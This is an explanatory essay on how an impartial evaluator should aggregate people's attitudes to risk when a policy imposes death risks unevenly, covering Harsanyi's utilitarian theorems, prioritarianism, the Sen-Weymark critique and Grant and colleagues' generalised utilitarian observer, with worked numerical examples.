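# Aggregating people's attitudes to risk when a policy imposes catastrophic risks unevenly

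## What has to be decided when a policy endangers some people more than others?

Many public decisions put people at risk of death or ruin, and most of these endanger some people more than others. A chemical plant endangers the families downwind, for example, and a vaccine endangers the few people who react badly to it. Welfare economists and moral philosophers study how an impartial evaluator, someone who favours nobody, should rank such policies. The evaluator has to combine many people's risks into one judgement, even though those people differ in how much danger they face and how much they would accept for the sake of a gain.

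A policy for a town of 10,000 people could take three forms. In the first, ten residents with a known allergy will certainly die and everyone else is safe. In the second, every resident has a 1 in 1,000 risk of dying, and one death makes no other death more or less likely. In the third, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that kills the whole town, and otherwise nobody is harmed. The expected number of deaths, which is the sum of each possible toll multiplied by its probability, is ten in all three cases.

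| | Ten known victims | Independent risks | One shared accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Risk to each person | Certain death for 10, none for 9,990 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that nobody dies | 0 | About 1 in 22,000 | 999 in 1,000 |
| Chance of more than 100 deaths | 0 | Practically 0 | 1 in 1,000 |

The versions differ in who bears the risk, whether the residents share it, and whether the deaths occur together. With independent risks, the death toll will fall between 4 and 16 about 96% of the time, so an official who considers only the number of deaths would see little difference between this policy and the one with ten known victims. But for any one resident without the allergy, it is exactly as dangerous as the shared accident.

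Real hazards show the same patterns. In *Evaluating risky prospects*, the philosopher Bovens (2014) points out that raw milk or eggs may cause a rare outbreak with mass casualties, scattered isolated deaths, or a steady toll among the elderly. The expected number of deaths does not distinguish between these cases. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, call it perhaps the most common measure of social risk, but complain that it captures neither worries about unequal exposure nor the wish to avoid large accidents.

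### Prospects and attitudes to risk

A prospect lists the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Bovens writes the prospect of a whole policy as a grid, with a row for each person and a column for each state of the world, or way events could turn out. Here is one of his grids, for three people who drink unregulated milk. The states are equally likely, and 0 stands for death and 1 for good health.

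| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Person 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Person 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each row shows one person's prospect, here a one-in-three chance of dying. Each column shows the final result for the group in one state. In every state, one person is dead and two are healthy.

To compare prospects, decision theorists give each outcome a number, its utility, then multiply each utility by the probability of the outcome and add. The sum is the expected utility of the prospect:

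EU = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

where the o's are the possible outcomes, the p's their probabilities and u the utility function. That a person ought to choose the prospect with the highest expected utility is the prevailing theory of rational choice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), which also lists risk aversion among four major challenges to it.

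Suppose a coin toss pays $16 on heads and $4 on tails, and a woman's utility is the square root of the money she gets. The toss has an expected utility of 3, the average of 4 and 2, while a sure $10 has a utility of about 3.16. She therefore prefers the sure $10, even though the toss also pays $10 on average. Economists define risk aversion as this preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the same average payoff. She is risk averse because her utility function is concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Going from $10 to $16 would add about 0.84 to her utility, while going from $10 to $4 would subtract about 1.16.

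One measure of her caution is the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that she finds exactly as good as the gamble. Hers is $9, because the square root of 9 is 3, which is her expected utility from the toss. A risk-neutral person would value the same toss at $10, so she would pay $1 to avoid the uncertainty. The more risk-averse a person is, the closer their certainty equivalent is to $4, the worst outcome.

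### Utility and welfare

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person's utility numbers can be derived from her choices among gambles. If her choices meet certain consistency conditions (for instance, she can compare any two gambles, and she never prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A), then each outcome can be given a number so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. These numbers are her von Neumann-Morgenstern (VNM) utilities.

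Stefánsson's *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* explains how to find a person's VNM utilities. The utility of an outcome between the best and the worst is found from the gamble between those two that the person considers exactly as good as getting the middle outcome for sure. For example, a patient with a chronic illness might be offered an operation that either cures or kills. If the patient is indifferent between the operation and living with the illness when the chance of success is 75%, and death counts as 0 and full health as 1, then life with the illness has a VNM utility of 0.75.

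A VNM utility of 0.75 for life with the illness doesn't imply that such a life is three-quarters as good as life in full health. Its welfare, meaning how well the life goes, may be only 0.5, and the patient may simply be cautious. As Greaves explains in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, the mathematics guarantees only that the two scales put the outcomes in the same order. The difference in spacing can change the decision. If the operation has a 60% chance of success, the patient refuses it, since 0.6 is less than 0.75, while an adviser who maximises expected welfare would recommend it, since 0.6 is more than 0.5.

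The economist Amartya Sen used this distinction to criticise fellow economist John Harsanyi, whose theorems are the best-known argument for adding up VNM utilities. Sen held that a sum of VNM utilities need not be a sum of welfare. Greaves answers that words like "well-being" had no precise spacing before decision theory, so Harsanyi was free to supply one. That may well clear Harsanyi of confusion, but the choice of spacing still matters, because "maximise the total" can recommend different policies on different spacings.

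The zero and unit of a VNM utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, and a person's choices among gambles don't determine how her unit compares with her neighbour's. Anyone who wants to add utilities across people must therefore bring in a common scale from outside. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey 2009) assumes one from the start and allows the numbers to represent whatever notion of advantage the evaluator thinks relevant, whether or not that is VNM utility.

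### From persons to a population

Once the numbers are comparable, a social welfare function can combine everyone's utility into a single figure by which to rank the results. The utilitarian function simply adds the utilities. *Consumption, Risk and Prioritarianism* (Adler and Treich, 2016) compares it with the prioritarian function, which applies a concave transformation to each person's utility before adding, so that a gain counts for more when it goes to someone badly off.

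Suppose two people have utilities of 16 and 4. The sum is 20, the same as if both had 10. A prioritarian who adds the square roots of utilities gets 6 for the unequal pair and about 6.32 for the equal one. Two people at 9 each would also score 6, so 9 is the "equally distributed equivalent" of the unequal pair. The arithmetic is the same as for the $16 and $4 coin toss, with people in place of outcomes. But the square root now expresses the evaluator's dislike of inequality between people, not either person's attitude to risk.

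When there is risk as well as inequality, the evaluator can work through the grid in two ways. An ex ante evaluator starts with the rows, valuing each person's prospect and then combining those values across people. An ex post evaluator starts with the columns, valuing each possible final distribution and then averaging over the states. Bovens remarks that "ex post" is a poor label, because this evaluation also happens before anyone knows which state will come about.

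Whether we first average across outcomes or add across people makes no difference to a utilitarian, since a sum of averages equals the average of the sums, but it can change a prioritarian's choice. In the example of the three milk drinkers, a regulation might remove the danger at a cost that leaves each of them with a utility of 2/3 for sure. Each also has an expected utility of 2/3 without the regulation, so an ex ante prioritarian is indifferent. An ex post prioritarian scores each column of the grid separately. If she adds the square roots of people's utilities, each column scores 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 without the regulation and about 2.45 with it, so she prefers the regulation.

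The two versions of prioritarianism can differ from utilitarianism in opposite directions. Adler and Treich imagine a planner who must divide a cake of unknown size between an earlier person and a later one. Under standard assumptions, compared with a utilitarian, the ex ante prioritarian gives the earlier person at least as much and the ex post prioritarian usually gives that person less.

The two directions rest on two principles, each hard to give up. According to the ex ante Pareto principle, if everyone prefers one prospect to another, the evaluator must prefer it too. (Greaves states a stronger form, which requires only that the prospect be better for somebody and worse for nobody.) According to dominance, one policy is better than another if it gives a better final outcome whatever happens. Fleurbaey defends dominance by imagining an adviser who shares the evaluator's ranking of final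 outcomes and knows which state will come about. The evaluator should surely follow that adviser, and when one policy is better in every state, she can work out what the advice would be.

If the milk regulation is slightly more expensive, so that it leaves everyone at 0.65, all three drinkers prefer to go without it, because their expected well-being is then 2/3. The Pareto principle therefore rules the regulation out. But an evaluator who ranks final outcomes by the sum of the square roots of people's well-being gives the regulated outcome about 2.42 and the unregulated one 2 in every state, so dominance requires her to regulate. She has to give up her view of inequality or one of the two principles. A utilitarian avoids this conflict, because the total is 2 without the regulation and 1.95 with it, whether she adds up expected or final well-being. Harsanyi's theorem extends this result into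 a general argument for adding up well-being.

### Three separate questions

*Whose attitude to risk should count?* Suppose a policy replaces every town resident's sure $9.50 with the toss for $16 or $4. Judged by their own attitudes to risk, the risk-neutral residents gain and those with square-root utility lose, although all face the same odds and sums. The evaluator could judge each resident's prospect by that resident's own attitude, or apply one attitude to all. She could also be more cautious on people's behalf than they are themselves. Bovens allows for an analyst who would regulate even where the people at risk are indifferent, because she is unwilling to accept the risk for them. This may look like meddling when the stakes are money, but less obviously so when the bad outcome is death and some of those exposed would never have taken the gamble.

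*At what stage should the evaluator combine people?* Deciding how to treat risk attitudes does not settle this. The evaluator can measure each resident's utility by her own choices among gambles, and so take her caution at face value, and still work through the grid column by column.

*Do inequality and catastrophe matter in themselves?* Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2013) distinguish two properties that a method of evaluation may have or lack. One is a preference for risk equity, which means sharing a given amount of danger more evenly. The other is catastrophe aversion, which means preferring a less variable death toll when the expected toll is the same. Public reactions to a disaster can look like catastrophe aversion. Stefánsson, in *Catastrophic Risk*, recalls the train accident at Kaprun in Austria, which killed 155 people and led to two days of national mourning. Road accidents killed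 552 people in Austria in 2010, but few would call that a catastrophe, and people were pleased that the yearly toll had been falling.

*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) reviews studies that asked people to choose between risks to other people's lives, and finds more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. It also quotes a case from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a family of four must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of them defective, though nobody knows which. If they each take a different plane, exactly one of them dies. If they fly together, there is a one-in-four chance that they all die, and otherwise they all live. Each person's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same either way, but Schelling would encourage them to fly together, because if they die, hardly anyone is left to grieve.

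But grief is a loss to the survivors, so an evaluator can count it in their utilities like any other loss. The evaluator can also count the harm to a remote village when its only two doctors die at once, Stefánsson's example of deaths that are much worse together than apart. The hard question is whether the evaluator should still give weight to deaths occurring together, or to danger being shared unequally, once the utilities include every such effect on people's lives.

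## Why do some theorists simply add up expected utilities?

Harsanyi thought that an evaluator should add up everyone's expected utility and choose the policy with the largest total, once the utilities include everything that matters to each person. She should give no extra weight to deaths occurring together or to danger being shared unequally. In the town of 10,000, if death counts as 0 and survival as 1 for every resident, the total is 9,990 whether the policy kills the ten known victims, exposes residents to independent risks or exposes them to the shared accident.

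Utilitarians had been adding up happiness since Bentham, but they said little about why. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) complain in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that Mill, Sidgwick and Hare all took the adding for granted. Many economists had given it up because critics had persuaded them that nobody can measure and compare utilities by intuition, as Harsanyi (1955) recounts in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. The economist Abram Bergson therefore let social welfare be any function that suited a person's values, and most people agreed only that it should rise when somebody gains and nobody loses.

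Harsanyi argued that risk leaves much less freedom than this. He sketched an argument about an impartial observer in a two-page note of 1953, and in 1955 he added what theorists now call the aggregation theorem. Blackorby, Donaldson and Weymark (1980), in *On John Harsanyi's Defences of Utilitarianism*, also examine a third defence, which needs no probabilities. It assumes that when a change affects only some people, its value doesn't depend on how well off everyone else is.

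### The aggregation theorem

The theorem rests on three assumptions:

1. Each person ranks prospects as expected utility theory requires.
2. The evaluator does so too.
3. The evaluator obeys the ex ante Pareto principle in its strong form, and she is indifferent between prospects that are equally good for everyone.

For expected utility theory, Harsanyi borrowed the axioms of the economist Jacob Marschak. The most important one is about substitution: if we replace one part of a gamble with something equally good, the whole gamble stays equally good. It follows from the three assumptions that the evaluator must rank policies by a weighted sum of expected utilities:

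W = a₁EU₁ + a₂EU₂ + … + aₙEUₙ

where EU₁ is the first person's expected utility, a₁ is the weight on it, and so on.

The reason is easiest to see with two people, Ana and Ben, who can each be healthy, chronically ill or dead. Both give health a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0. Ana, who is more cautious, gives illness 0.75, while Ben gives it 0.5. The evaluator gives 1 to both being healthy and 0 to both being dead. The steps below, adapted from the proof by Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, derive the number she must give to both being ill.

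1. Compare two coin tosses. In the joint toss, heads leaves both people ill and tails kills both. In the split toss, heads leaves Ana ill and kills Ben, while tails leaves Ben ill and kills Ana. Each person has an even chance of illness or death in either toss, so by the Pareto principle the tosses are equally good.
2. The evaluator maximises expected utility, so the joint toss is worth half the value of "both ill". The split toss is worth half the value of "only Ana alive, and ill" plus half the value of "only Ben alive, and ill". Since the tosses are equally good, "both ill" is worth the sum of those two values.
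3. Now suppose that Ben dies whatever happens. Ana finds illness exactly as good as a 75% chance of health and a 25% chance of death, and it makes no difference to Ben. By the Pareto principle, the evaluator must agree with Ana. So "only Ana alive, and ill" is worth 0.75a, where a is the value of "only Ana alive, and healthy". By the same reasoning, "only Ben alive, and ill" is worth 0.5b.
4. "Both ill" is therefore worth 0.75a + 0.5b.

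The same steps work for any other outcomes and larger groups. If the evaluator thinks saving Ana alone is as good as saving Ben alone, a and b are both one half, and "both ill" is worth 0.625.

The argument depends mostly on comparing the two tosses. They differ only in whether the deaths occur together, so if Ana and Ben are both indifferent to that, the Pareto principle requires the evaluator to be indifferent too. For the same reason, she must rank the town's independent risks and its shared accident equally. The policy with ten known victims ranks equally with these only if she also gives everyone the same weight.

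Harsanyi's original 1955 proof had two minor gaps. He assumed only that the evaluator is indifferent between two options when everyone else is, which he noted allows negative weights unless we add another postulate. He also relied on being able to combine any outcome for one person with any outcome for another, but, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out, he made this assumption explicit only in 1992. Most critics attack the assumptions themselves. The economist Peter Diamond, for instance, denied that the evaluator should maximise expected utility, because she may think it fairer to toss a coin between two people than simply to pick one.

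### Setting the scales

People's attitudes to risk enter the sum only through the curvature of their utility functions. Suppose the earlier policy, which replaces a sure $9.50 with the toss for $16 or $4, affects only Ana, who has square-root utility, and Ben, who is risk neutral. Ana's expected utility falls from about 3.08 to 3. If Ben's utility equals the number of dollars he gets, his expected utility rises from 9.5 to 10. The total goes up, so the evaluator adopts the policy.

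But Ben would make the same choices if we divided his utilities by ten. His gain would then be 0.05, less than Ana's loss, so the evaluator would reject the policy.

| Scales | Ben's gain | Ana's loss | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben: dollars. Ana: square root of dollars | 0.500 | 0.082 | Adopt |
| Ben: dollars divided by 10. Ana: as before | 0.050 | 0.082 | Reject |
| Both: 0 for $0 and 1 for $16 | 0.031 | 0.021 | Adopt |
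| Both: 0 for $0 and 1 for $100 | 0.005 | 0.008 | Reject |

Some theorists use a scale that looks even-handed, with everyone's utility running from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. As the last two rows show, the verdict can then depend on how good the best outcome is, even if nobody has any chance of getting it. The zero points don't matter, because adding 100 to all of Ben's utilities adds 100 to the total both with and without the policy.

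So the evaluator needs an outside comparison between a unit of Ben's utility and a unit of Ana's. Writing the theorem as an unweighted sum does not remove this need, because the weights are then built into the scales used for each person's utility. Greaves accepts this criticism of Harsanyi, agreeing that even if VNM utility measures each person's welfare correctly, he has established only that the evaluator should maximise some weighted sum of welfare.

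Harsanyi held that anyone who accepts his assumptions must act as if she compared people's utilities, much as a rational gambler must act as if she had probabilities in mind. That is true, but it is easy to act as if one had made some comparison, and the theorem does not identify the right one. Harsanyi also offered a rule of evidence: if two people do not differ in any way we can observe, it is unwarranted to assume that one gets more satisfaction than the other from the same things. He conceded that the rule is weaker when the people differ observably in some other respect, as Ana and Ben do in their choices among gambles.

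### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi's other argument starts from what impartiality requires. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, imagine a poor person who recommends an income distribution that heavily favours the poor. We can't tell whether the recommendation reflects fair judgement or self-interest. We would not have this doubt if the person did not know whether they were rich or poor.

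Harsanyi's observer therefore ranks policies as if she had an equal chance of being each person affected. In the town, she has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being any given resident. Under the policy with ten known victims, her chance of being one of them is 10 in 10,000, or 1 in 1,000, which is the same risk of death she faces under the other two policies.

The observer also has to imagine having the other person's tastes. Harsanyi explained in a 1955 footnote that she should judge each position by the attitudes of the person who holds it, not by her own. He later turned this into a principle of acceptance, which requires the observer, when she compares two prospects from Ana's position, to prefer the one Ana prefers. If Ana would refuse a gamble that the observer would take for herself, the observer must refuse it when she imagines being Ana.

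The sum follows quickly. On the assumption that she is Ana, the observer ranks every gamble as Ana does. Two expected utility scales that rank all gambles alike can differ only in their zero and their unit, so her utility for being Ana is Ana's own utility, stretched by some factor s and shifted by some constant c. The same goes for Ben. With an even chance of being either, her expected utility is

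½(s₁EU₁ + c₁) + ½(s₂EU₂ + c₂)

where 1 stands for Ana and 2 for Ben. The constants are the same under every policy, which again leaves a weighted sum.

Harsanyi believed that this gave him the plain average of everyone's utilities with no further ethical assumption, as he wrote in a passage quoted in *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*. But the equal chances supply only the two halves. The factors s₁ and s₂ depend on how the observer compares, say, Ana's step from illness to health with Ben's. The principle of acceptance does not cover that comparison, because applying it never involves comparing one person's position with another's.

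The observer may not be able to make the comparison at all. Mongin and Pivato doubt that someone could take on all the relevant preferences of Cleopatra or Shakespeare, and if she sets aside every preference of her own, it is unclear who is doing the judging. They also report an objection by the economist Prasanta Pattanaik. An observer who weighs the chance of being Ben against the chance of being Ana needs an attitude to risk of her own, and two equally impartial observers could have different ones. (A later version of the theorem, by the economist Simon Grant and co-authors, lets the observer care which person she would be when she faces a given risk.)

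The philosopher John Rawls also had people choose without knowing their place in society, but he denied that they should use probabilities, and had them make the worst-off position as good as possible. Impartiality therefore doesn't lead to a sum by itself. The sum comes from also assuming that people have an equal chance of being in each position and that they choose according to expected utility theory.

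### Is the evaluator exactly as cautious as the people affected?

When people are all alike and all share the same fate, an evaluator who adds up their expected utilities must share their attitude to risk. Suppose every resident has square-root utility and one coin toss decides whether they all get $16 or all get $4. Each resident finds the toss exactly as good as a sure $9, so the Pareto principle requires the evaluator to agree. She can't be more cautious on their behalf, as Bovens's analyst wanted to be.

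When people's attitudes to risk differ, an evaluator who adds up their expected utilities has no single attitude to copy. Suppose one fair coin toss decides whether Ana and Ben both get $16 or both get $4. Ana's utility is the square root of her dollars, so she finds the toss as good as a sure $9. Ben's utility is proportional to his dollars, so he finds it as good as a sure $10. If we measure Ben's utility in dollars, the evaluator finds the toss as good as a sure $9.86 for each of them. If we divide his utilities by ten, which gives him less weight in the sum, the figure falls to $9.38. Her caution always lies between theirs, and exactly where depends on how their utilities are weighted.

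The claim that adding up expected utilities reflects people's attitudes to risk fails for policies that only put lives at risk. If the only outcomes are life and death, each person's utility function has just two points, so it has no curvature to represent an attitude to risk. An evaluator would rank policies the same way for a town of daredevils as for a town of very timid people. If she weighted everyone equally, she would be neutral about risk in the number of deaths, however much the residents dislike risk in other matters.

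Their caution matters again when the policy offers a benefit in return for the risk. When ill, Ana will accept an operation only if the risk of death is below 25%, while Ben will accept any risk below 50%. An operation that kills 30% of patients and cures the rest would lower Ana's expected utility from 0.75 to 0.7 and raise Ben's from 0.5 to 0.7. If the evaluator gives them equal weight, she would rather both had the operation than neither.

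### A sum of utilities or a sum of welfare?

Sen raised his objection about VNM utility and welfare in the 1970s, and the economist John Weymark developed it later. If everyone's VNM utility is the square root of their welfare, two people with a welfare of 5 each have a total utility of about 4.47, while two people with 10 and 0 have about 3.16. The evaluator prefers the equal outcome, although total welfare is the same in both. She satisfies all of Harsanyi's assumptions but ranks outcomes as a prioritarian would. The philosopher Cibinel likewise treats the theorem as an argument for utilitarianism only if we equate utility with welfare.

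In a reply that Greaves quotes, Harsanyi rejected Sen's position as a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation", in which people would choose policies as good utilitarians do but refuse to call themselves utilitarians. If we use VNM utility to represent a person's interests, he could not see what we would gain by calling something else her welfare.

Greaves supports her defence of Harsanyi with an analogy. We can agree which of two cubic packages is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the width or twice the volume, and we are free to choose. She thinks we are also free to choose what "twice as much welfare" means. Physicists made a similar choice about "mass" when relativity distinguished two quantities that the old notion had treated as one.

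The reply is less convincing if we can compare gains in welfare without mentioning gambles. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list several ways to try. We could ask how many years in poor health are as good as one year in good health, but this assumes that welfare adds up over time. A more general method is to ask people to compare changes. If going from death to illness is as great an improvement as going from illness to health, then illness lies halfway between death and health. A patient could sensibly say this and still refuse an operation with an even chance of killing her. It seems natural to describe her as cautious about her welfare, but we can't describe her that way in Harsanyi's terminology.

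Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's own suggestion for closing the gap is Bernoulli's hypothesis, the principle that one prospect is better for a person than another if and only if its expected welfare is higher. Utility and welfare would then differ only in their zero point and unit. The hypothesis is hard to believe at first, because it implies that an even chance of doubling your welfare or losing all of it is as good for you as keeping what you have. But they argue for it indirectly, starting from impartiality.

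Suppose that the evaluator thinks it makes no difference who has which level of welfare. Let Ana's utility be the square root of her welfare, and let Ben's be his welfare multiplied by some number k. If one of them has a welfare of 16 and the other 4, it should not matter which is which:

4 + 4k = 2 + 16k

so k must be 1/6. But now suppose the levels are 9 and 4. The total is about 3.67 if Ana has the 9 and 3.5 if Ben has it, so it does matter. No value of k works for every swap. The evaluator can be impartial in this sense only if everyone has the same attitude to risk in welfare, and if there must be a single correct attitude, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest, neutrality is the obvious candidate.

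One could just as well conclude that an assumption is wrong. People seem to differ in how much welfare they would stake on a gamble, and the argument implies that at least some of them are mistaken about what is good for them.

### Transforming each person's welfare separately

There is a way to keep the sum without denying that people differ. Risk-prioritarianism, a recent proposal, takes welfare to be measurable apart from any gambles and treats each person's VNM utility as a transformation of her welfare:

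W = U₁(w₁) + U₂(w₂) + … + Uₙ(wₙ)

An ordinary prioritarian applies the same concave function to everybody. Here each person's own attitude to risk determines the function, so it is concave for cautious people and linear for risk-neutral people.

The drawback is that it now matters who has which level of welfare. With k at 1/6, raising Ana's welfare from 4 to 5 adds about 0.24 to the total, while the same change for Ben adds about 0.17. Raising welfare from 16 to 17 adds about 0.12 for Ana and still 0.17 for Ben. The evaluator should therefore help Ana first when both are badly off and Ben first when both are well off, even if no risk is involved.

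Ana and Ben might agree to this in advance, even though it looks like favouritism. Suppose they are equally likely to end up both at 4 or both at 16, and the evaluator can then give one of them an extra unit of welfare. If she tosses a coin, each has an equal chance of ending up at 4, 5, 16 or 17. If she follows the risk-prioritarian plan, Ana gets 5 or 16 and Ben gets 4 or 17. Each person's expected welfare is 10.5 either way. Ana prefers the plan because it rules out her worst outcome, and Ben doesn't mind because he is risk neutral. The plan is therefore better by the Pareto principle.

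The view also doesn't favour any particular person. If Ana and Ben swapped both their welfare and their attitudes to risk, the evaluator's ranking would stay the same.

The argument is weaker when there was never any uncertainty. If Ben has always been at 4, he can fairly object to Ana getting priority over him because of his attitude to gambles that nobody offered him. A defender can reply that Ben's willingness to take risks is a sort of gamble for which he is partly responsible, but people choose their temperament much less freely than they choose a bet.

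The scaling problem also returns. Setting k at 1/6 makes a small gain in welfare count equally for Ana and Ben when both are at 9. A higher k would favour Ben over a wider range, and a lower k would favour Ana. Choosing k requires a judgement about when a cautious person's claim becomes more urgent than a bold person's, and neither of Harsanyi's arguments provides one.

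## Should it matter which person carries the risk?

When Harsanyi's impartial observer imagines being Ana, who is cautious, or Ben, who is bold, she adopts that person's attitude to risk. But if one of them must face a risk whose possible results would each be as good or bad for Ana as for Ben, she doesn't care which of them faces it. In *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*, Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2010) show how an impartial observer can care who faces the risk, and what she has to give up to do so.

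### Accidents of birth and life chances

The observer faces two kinds of lottery. An identity lottery, which she only imagines, gives her a chance of being each person. Grant and colleagues call its results accidents of birth. An outcome lottery assigns a probability to each possible result of a policy. Ana and Ben really face the outcome lottery, so its risks are their life chances.

Suppose Ana and Ben both need a treatment, and there is only enough for one of them. The observer judges that either would have a welfare of 1 with it and 0 without it. She compares four situations:

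| | Chance that she is Ana | Chance that Ana gets the treatment | Chance that she ends up with the treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana gets it outright | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Coin toss, as either person | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Coin toss, as Ana | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Coin toss, as Ben | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Harsanyi's observer has the same chance of getting the treatment in every row, so she values each row at ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5.

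The last two rows are the troubling ones. Suppose Ana's VNM utility is the square root of her welfare and Ben's is equal to his welfare. The toss gives each an expected utility of 0.5. Ben finds it as good as a sure welfare of 0.5, but Ana finds it only as good as a sure 0.25, because the square root of 0.25 is 0.5. It therefore seems better to face the toss as Ben than as Ana.

Harsanyi's observer can't agree, because she treats the two kinds of lottery as interchangeable. For her, being Ana and tossing a coin for the treatment is as good as knowing that Ana will get it and tossing a coin over whether to be Ana or Ben. Being Ben and tossing for the treatment is also as good as that, so facing the toss as Ana must be as good as facing it as Ben. This reasoning treats both people's risks as a risk for the observer and leaves out Ana's particular dislike of the toss.

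### The generalised utilitarian observer

Grant and colleagues keep the two lotteries apart and assume that:

1. When the observer is certain to be a particular person, she ranks policies as that person does. This is Harsanyi's principle of acceptance.
2. Each person ranks outcome lotteries as expected utility theory requires.
3. The observer applies the theory's substitution principle to identity lotteries. If being Carl under one policy is as good as being Dora under another, then mixing an equal chance of being Carl into the first and of being Dora into the second doesn't change how she ranks the two.

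They also assume that whenever somebody prefers one policy to another, somebody else has the opposite preference. This "absence of unanimity" is less odd than it sounds, because nobody needs to imagine being someone else to reject a policy that everyone dislikes.

Their first theorem is that an observer with complete, consistent and continuous preferences satisfies these assumptions if and only if she ranks policies by

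V = z₁φ₁(U₁) + z₂φ₂(U₂) + … + zₙφₙ(Uₙ)

where z₁ is her chance of being the first person, U₁ is that person's expected utility, and φ₁ is some increasing function, which can be different for each person. To rank policies impartially, she sets all the z's equal.

The proof has two steps. Suppose that, under some policy, being Ana is the best position anyone could be in and being Ben is the worst. The observer can then score any other position by asking what chance of being Ana rather than Ben, under that policy, would be exactly as good. By the third assumption, the scores average. If being Carl scores 0.8 and being Dora scores 0.4 under the same policy, an even chance of being either scores 0.6. (If no single policy covers the whole range, two overlapping ones do, and absence of unanimity guarantees the overlap.)

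By acceptance, the scores for being Ana under each policy rank the policies in the same order as Ana's expected utility does. Each score is therefore an increasing function, Ana's φ, of her expected utility, but the gaps between scores need not be proportional to the gaps in her expected utility. For Harsanyi's observer they must be proportional, because he applies expected utility theory to her ranking of outcome lotteries as well. Each person's φ is then a straight line, and the result is again the weighted sum.

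In the example, φ converts each person's utility back into welfare, so φ(u) = u² for Ana and φ(u) = u for Ben. The toss is worth 0.25 when Ana faces it and 0.5 when Ben does.

The observer reaches this result without any special concern about risk. By acceptance, being Ana with the toss is as good as being Ana with a sure 0.25. The observer considers a given level of welfare equally good for either person, so being Ana with 0.25 is as good as being Ben with 0.25. Ben prefers the toss to a sure 0.25, so, by acceptance again, being Ben with the toss is better than being Ana with the toss.

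The functions also record how the observer compares people. If we divide all of Ben's utilities by ten, his φ multiplies them by ten again, and no verdict changes. This removes the arbitrariness of adding up people's raw utilities, but only because the observer has already compared Ana's position with Ben's, and the theorem doesn't specify how she should make that comparison.

### When the observer would rather be one person than another

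Two people's risks are similar, as Grant and colleagues define the term, when the observer considers the possible results equally good for both people, and equally likely. The treatment toss is a similar risk for Ana and Ben. Grant and colleagues prove that the observer would always rather face such risks as person i than as person j exactly when φᵢ⁻¹(φⱼ(u)) is convex, meaning that its slope never falls as u rises. This function takes a utility level of j's and gives the utility level of i's that the observer considers equally good. With Ben as i and Ana as j it is u², which is convex, so the observer would rather face any similar risk as Ben. If the toss is between welfare levels of 1 and 0.25, for example, facing it is worth about 0.56 as Ana and 0.625 as Ben.

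A single φ works for everybody if and only if the observer never minds which person faces similar risks. Economists often make the same simplification when they use one person to represent a whole population.

A person-specific φ also matters when the only possible outcomes are life and death. Harsanyi's observer must then treat daredevils and timid people alike, but the generalised utilitarian observer can treat them differently. Suppose Ana finds chronic illness as bad as a 25% risk of death, and Ben finds it as bad as a 50% risk. If the observer thinks the illness is equally bad for both, she must also think that a 25% risk of death for Ana is as bad as a 50% risk for Ben.

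Different observers could still reach different verdicts. Grant and colleagues consider observers who know everyone's preferences and agree on how well off each person would be under every policy. Even these observers may have different attitudes to the imaginary lottery over identities, and so use different φ's. The economist William Vickrey's observer imagines only other people's circumstances and judges them by her own preferences. She needs only one φ, but Ana's and Ben's attitudes to risk then play no role.

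### Fairness can pull the other way

Diamond would toss a coin for the treatment because he thinks that is fairer than simply giving it to Ana. Many societies seem to agree, since they have used lotteries to allocate school places, public housing, kidney machines and military service. Harsanyi replied in 1975 that such lotteries are unnecessary, because "the great lottery of (pre-)life" has already given each child an equal chance of being anyone.

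So the dispute is about whether an imaginary lottery is as good as a real one. Grant and colleagues define a preference for life chances. In this example, it means that the observer would rather be Ana and toss a coin for the treatment than know that Ana will get the treatment and toss a coin over whom to be. They prove that a generalised utilitarian observer has this preference in general if and only if every φ is concave. If she is always indifferent, every φ is a straight line and she is a utilitarian. In that case, we don't need to assume that the individuals obey expected utility theory, because this follows from the other assumptions.

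But respecting Ana's caution made her φ convex. The table compares Harsanyi's observer with three others. The first respects Ana's and Ben's attitudes to risk, as above. The second values fairness, so she uses φ(u) = √u for two risk-neutral people. The third takes the square root of Ana's and Ben's certainty equivalents in welfare, which gives φ(u) = u for Ana and φ(u) = √u for Ben.

| | Harsanyi | Respects attitudes | Values fairness | Does both |
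|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana gets it outright | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coin toss, as either person | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Coin toss, as Ana | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Coin toss, as Ben | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The observer who only respects attitudes is equally willing to give the treatment to Ana or Ben, and prefers either to tossing a coin, because the toss exposes both to a risk that one of them hates. In the town of 10,000, if every resident is like Ana, this observer assigns a total of 9,990 to the policy with ten known victims and about 9,980 to the policy that exposes everyone to a 1 in 1,000 risk, so she chooses the ten known deaths. An observer who uses √u for everyone assigns about 9,995 to the shared risk and chooses that instead.

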